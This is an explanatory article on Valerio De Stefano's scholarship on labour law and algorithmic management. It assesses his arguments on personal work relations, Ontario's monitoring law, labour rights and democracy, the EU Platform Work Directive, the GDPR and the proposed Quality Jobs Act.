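Bernicchia-Freeman (2023) reviewed *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* for the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, the journal of De Stefano's own law school. One bookseller's page quotes the journal's description of the book as "an enjoyable read from cover to cover". Aloisi and De Stefano still write together, most recently on the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act.

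### Labour rights for personal work

With another group of colleagues, De Stefano has argued that labour law should protect many people who have no boss. Nicola Countouris, whom he had consulted in London in 2012, and Mark Freedland, an emeritus professor at Oxford, had developed the concept of the "personal work relation". Countouris and De Stefano addressed the question for European unions in a 2019 book, *New Trade Union Strategies for New Forms of Employment*. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they joined Freedland and Keith Ewing of King's College London in arguing in Social Europe that the crisis had exposed the vulnerability of people outside conventional employment.

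Their proposed definition of a worker, also in Social Europe, includes every employee, as well as self-employed people who have no staff and do not rely on substantial assets. A delivery rider with a bicycle would qualify, as would a translator with a laptop and six regular clients, but the owner of three lorries who employs two drivers would not. Nobody would have to prove that a company controls their work, which riders have spent years trying to show in court. De Stefano used a similar test in his draft of the ILO convention.

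Before the 2024 European elections, he returned to the subject with Countouris and John Hendy, a barrister and Labour member of the House of Lords. They wrote in Social Europe (2024) that the self-employed now have significantly lower median earnings than employees, so the old assumption that they can look after themselves no longer holds. The EU's Platform Work Directive had already extended most of its rights, including those on algorithms, to everyone who works through a platform. While the directive was being negotiated, France had objected that presuming riders to be employees would ignore those who wanted to stay self-employed. The personal work proposal largely avoids that problem, because people could stay self-employed and still have labour rights.

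A more serious objection is that the proposal could weaken employee status. If self-employed riders already had basic rights, judges might see less need to declare them employees, and companies might move existing staff onto cheaper contracts. De Stefano made much the same argument against a third category in 2016, and the 2024 article acknowledges that employers exploit the intermediate categories in Spain, Germany and the United Kingdom. The proposal differs because it gives everyone the same protection, leaving no cheaper category to move people into. But this works only if lawmakers adopt the whole proposal. The minimum wage guarantee in Convention No. 193 covers only employees, so a company could still save money by calling its riders self-employed.

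The proposal is also hard to reconcile with "Negotiating the algorithm", which justified much of labour law by the employer's power to give orders. The translator chooses her clients and her hours. She would clearly benefit from protection from discrimination and a right to bargain over fees, but it is much less clear which of her six clients should limit her working week or pay for her holidays. De Stefano's 2018 paper gives a partial answer, which is that labour rights are human rights and companies now supervise some self-employed people much as they do employees. That is a strong argument for covering the rider, but it leaves open which rights the translator needs and who should pay for them.

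## What has he done and argued at Osgoode Hall since 2022?

De Stefano became a full professor at Osgoode in January 2022. That June, the Canadian government named him the first Canada Research Chair in Innovation, Law and Society. The government funds these chairs to help universities attract and keep strong researchers. De Stefano holds a Tier 2 chair, which is for researchers whom reviewers expect to become leaders in their field, rather than a Tier 1 chair, which is for established leaders. It lasts five years, and the university can apply to renew it once.

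YFile reported that his chair is worth 600,000 Canadian dollars over the five years. Osgoode had proposed the subject and invited applications from around the world. The term should end in 2027, and his Osgoode profile mentions no renewal.

Since 2024 De Stefano has also been general editor of the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal*, which published the special issues he guest-edited in 2016 and 2019. He belongs to the network of AI experts at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. York University gave him a research award in 2023, and Osgoode gave him a teaching award in 2024.

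### Ontario's monitoring law

In 2022 Ontario became the first Canadian province to require employers with 25 or more employees to tell those employees how and why they are monitored electronically. De Stefano argued on an Osgoode podcast that the law did not go far enough. He also wrote about the law's limits for the Oxford Human Rights Hub, a website on human rights law.

The law mainly requires disclosure. Suppose an insurance company in Toronto photographs its remote staff through their webcams every ten minutes. If its written policy describes the photos and their purpose, the company has complied. An employee who finds the photos intrusive cannot use the law to stop them. In the Bărbulescu case, by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights expected national courts to ask whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method. Disclosure still has some value, because employees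 and unions can hardly challenge monitoring they don't know about.

### Labour law and democracy

In December 2025 De Stefano gave a keynote speech at a conference of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, and UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions. The foundation published a revised version in April 2026 as *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order*. The same month he wrote a shorter essay, Social Europe's *Silicon Valley's Anti-Democratic Turn Begins at Work* (2026). He told the conference that his was not a "detached look", and both texts are more openly political than his earlier work. The argument has five steps:

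1. The law gives employers their authority over workers.
2. AI and algorithmic management extend that authority.
3. Data protection law cannot limit it enough on its own.
4. Unions must therefore be able to bargain over workplace software.
5. People who only take orders at work become less inclined to govern themselves as citizens, so weak labour rights damage democracy too.

De Stefano made the point about authority in 2018 and now illustrates it by comparing employers with landlords. A landlord normally cannot tell a tenant what to wear, even on the landlord's own property, but an employer can often tell an employee what to wear and may also punish her for something she posted online in her own time. He argues that people should keep their rights as citizens at work, and recalls an Italian labour movement slogan from the 1960s and 1970s about bringing the constitution inside the factory.

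De Stefano argues, as he and Aloisi did in their book, that software extends employers' power through constant monitoring and predictions. An employer may act on a prediction that someone is about to have a child or join a union. He thinks very few managers will ignore an expensive system's recommendation to fire somebody, even if they suspect it is wrong.

A survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme, seems to contradict him, but its figures don't show how often managers reject the software's recommendations. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. A manager who approves every warning the software recommends is still a person taking a decision. De Stefano gives no figure for rejections either, so he is relying on a general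 view of how workplaces function.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets employers, like other companies, use personal data on several grounds, including the person's consent. De Stefano calls consent at work "little more than a fiction", because an employee can rarely refuse someone who gives her orders. European data protection authorities largely share this view, so employers tend to rely on other grounds.

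One of these is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. The European Commission has proposed widening this ground in a package called the Digital Omnibus. De Stefano doubts the assurance that the change would not affect workers' data.

The GDPR protects workers' data, but it has no rule on how many boxes they should have to pack in an hour. A warehouse that complied fully might collect only the times at which workers scan each item, tell them so and delete the records after a month, but it could still use those records to set an exhausting pace.

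De Stefano argues that pay and shifts remain subjects for collective bargaining when software sets them, because the employer still decides. He later made the same argument about Convention No. 193. In many European countries, an employer must consult the works council, an elected body that represents staff, or reach an agreement before installing cameras. Yet companies often introduce far more intrusive software without an equivalent safeguard. Germany is a partial exception because its lawmakers have extended the works council's rights to AI.

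Detailed legislation with more labour inspectors is an alternative, but De Stefano insists on bargaining because employers organise work collectively. A warehouse sets one target for everybody, and one worker's successful complaint may leave it in place for the rest. Bargaining does little for people in workplaces without a union, so they would also need minimum rights in legislation.

### Does obedience at work weaken democracy?

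De Stefano begins the last step of his argument with Curtis Yarvin, an American writer who wants private city-states run by chief executives to replace democratic governments. Residents could leave but not vote. De Stefano observes that employees have been told much the same for decades, that they are free to quit but have no right to challenge management. He calls what people learn in such workplaces a "pedagogy of obedience".

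He also cites the technology investor Marc Andreessen, who says Silicon Valley turned against the Democratic Party when companies could no longer fully control their staff. After 2020, employees had demanded that their firms take diversity and the social effects of their products seriously. De Stefano concludes that the technology industry's move to the right is partly, though not openly, about control of the workplace. Andreessen's account is good evidence of how he sees the change, but one investor's recollection cannot establish why others made it.

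To support his claim that working in an ordinary company makes people want city-states like Yarvin's, De Stefano relies on studies that found a correlation between having little autonomy at work and supporting extremist parties. The resemblance between the two doesn't show this by itself. The works he links to include a 2024 French working paper on working conditions and voting.

A correlation like this would appear if he were right, but it could have other causes. Jobs with little autonomy are often badly paid, and people with less schooling are more likely to hold them. Low pay or a lack of other opportunities could draw voters to extremist parties regardless of how much autonomy they have at work. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. People who prefer clear hierarchies may also be more willing to take these jobs.

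Even if the jobs affect votes, obedience may not be the reason. De Stefano thinks workers who are constantly told that someone else will decide stop trusting their own judgement, and then support leaders who promise to decide for them. But a warehouse worker might instead vote for an extremist party because she is furious at being ordered about and the party promises to humble the people in charge. Following the same people as they move between jobs, or as their employer introduces monitoring software, would give better evidence. The correlation he reports concerns autonomy in general, so it is weaker evidence about AI.

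His practical demands don't depend on this claim about democracy. A worker has good reasons to want a say in the software that sets her shifts even if it has no effect on how she votes. The claim matters more for how much priority governments should give to labour law, and on that question his evidence is still thin.

### The Platform Work Directive and other workplaces

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is a model for the rules De Stefano wants. It requires member states to write protections for platform workers into national law, including a presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law treats that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

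The rules on algorithmic management, most of which also cover self-employed people, prohibit platforms from using automated systems to process personal data about:

- a worker's emotional or psychological state
- her private conversations
- her activities when she is not working or offering to work
- the likelihood that she will exercise a fundamental right, for example by joining a union

The directive also requires platforms to explain which automated systems they use and to let workers contest important decisions. In the earlier example, a company closed a driver's account because its software mistook cancelled trips for cheating. Under the directive, a person must decide whether to close her account, and the company must give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. If she requests a review, the company has two weeks to reply. These rules are considerably more precise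 than those in Convention No. 193.

The directive would prohibit a delivery platform from using software to estimate which workers are likely to strike, based on whom they swap shifts with. That prohibition would not cover a supermarket chain that did the same with its cashiers. Under the GDPR, a court would have to decide whether the chain's use of the data was fair, necessary and proportionate, and the regulation leaves those terms open.

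De Stefano wants courts to settle their meaning by looking at the directive. He argues that a practice EU lawmakers judged disproportionate for riders cannot be proportionate for cashiers in the same legal system. He also wants member states to make more use of Article 88 of the GDPR, which lets them add employment-specific rules through legislation or collective agreements.

The chain's lawyers could answer that lawmakers deliberately limited these bans to platforms and would have put them in general law if they had wanted them to apply everywhere. That objection is serious, because a court is supposed to interpret the GDPR and leave extending another law to legislators. De Stefano's argument is still persuasive on predicting strikes, since a cashier's right to strike is no weaker than a rider's. It is less persuasive on the two-week deadline, which a judge could not easily derive from a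 word like "fairness". The AI Act has already closed much of the gap on emotions, since it has prohibited AI systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

The directive's effect will depend on national governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write it into law. On that day the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). De Stefano and Aloisi had warned in Social Europe's *Gig workers in Europe* that platforms find inventive ways to avoid rules, such as hiring through intermediaries.

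### Demands for the Quality Jobs Act

Legislation covering all workplaces would make De Stefano's reading of the GDPR less important. The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could do this, and on 30 November 2026 he and Aloisi set out what they wanted from it. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, ask for a minimum set of rights in every sector:

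- Workers and their representatives should know which systems the employer uses and which data and criteria shape important decisions.
- Employers should assess the risks to equality, health, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and while they use it.
- The law should ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity.
- Workers should have a right to independent human review, and employers should have to suspend harmful systems.
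- Employers should remain responsible for software they buy, and its vendors should answer for flaws.
- Collective bargaining should cover the introduction and design of a system, because hearing about it shortly before installation gives workers no real influence.

To show that the problem extends well beyond platforms, they cite the Eurobarometer survey, in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies said they use AI or algorithmic management. The figure is accurate but covers more than the management of workers, and the most common use was customer service. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 36 per cent of the companies already using such tools used them to monitor performance. That is about 15 per cent of all the companies surveyed, and most users described their use as limited and experimental.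 But the survey left out the largest employers, including the kind of warehouse company that De Stefano often writes about.

Aloisi and De Stefano also cite a Eurofound study that links algorithmic performance monitoring to greater strain, exhaustion and work-family conflict. This is more relevant to their argument than the 42 per cent, although it doesn't show whether the monitoring caused the strain. They respond to the worry that worker involvement slows innovation by citing an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains from the technology. Three firms are a small sample, and Germany has a long tradition of works councils, so the result may not hold in countries where managers and staff are less used to negotiating.

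### What employers say, and what the Commission has done

Employers' organisations doubt that Europe needs another law. Elin Lilliehöök, a policy adviser at the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, argues in *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?* that the EU already has extensive rules and should concentrate on clarifying and enforcing them. Lilliehöök wants the Commission to show first that there is a gap that better enforcement or guidance cannot fill. Otherwise, Lilliehöök argues, new rules would add paperwork and legal uncertainty and make companies more reluctant to invest. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, also warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federation considers job quality in Europe generally good.

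Aloisi and De Stefano have the better case on whether a gap exists. Pape, who writes for the European Parliament's research service, notes that the AI Act puts fewer duties on employers than on the companies that provide the systems. The platform directive's safeguards apply only to platforms, and the GDPR is unclear about when an employer may monitor staff. The AI Act's definition of AI also excludes some software, such as a simple program that ranks staff by sales. Guidance could clarify the GDPR but cannot create a right to negotiate.

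The point about uncertainty is stronger, since 49 per cent of companies in the Eurobarometer survey named legal uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI. Clear rules could reduce it, but another law that overlaps with the AI Act and the GDPR could make it worse. Much would depend on whether the new act states how the three laws apply together.

Lilliehöök also wants the EU to respect national labour market models. Swedish employers already have to negotiate with unions before making important changes, so EU legislation might add little in Sweden. It would matter more where unions are weak, although a right to bargain is also hardest to use there.

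The Commission asked employers and unions for their views in two rounds. The second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and covered five areas, including algorithmic management (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). In a statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, the European Trade Union Confederation complained that many of the options were not legislative and would change little. Parliament had already called for a directive on algorithmic management in December 2025.

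Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped to have the proposal adopted in early December 2026, but the Commission had not published one by 5 December. It had also not confirmed whether it would propose a single directive or several laws, as DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* noted during the consultation. Once the Commission publishes a proposal, Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the text. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws.
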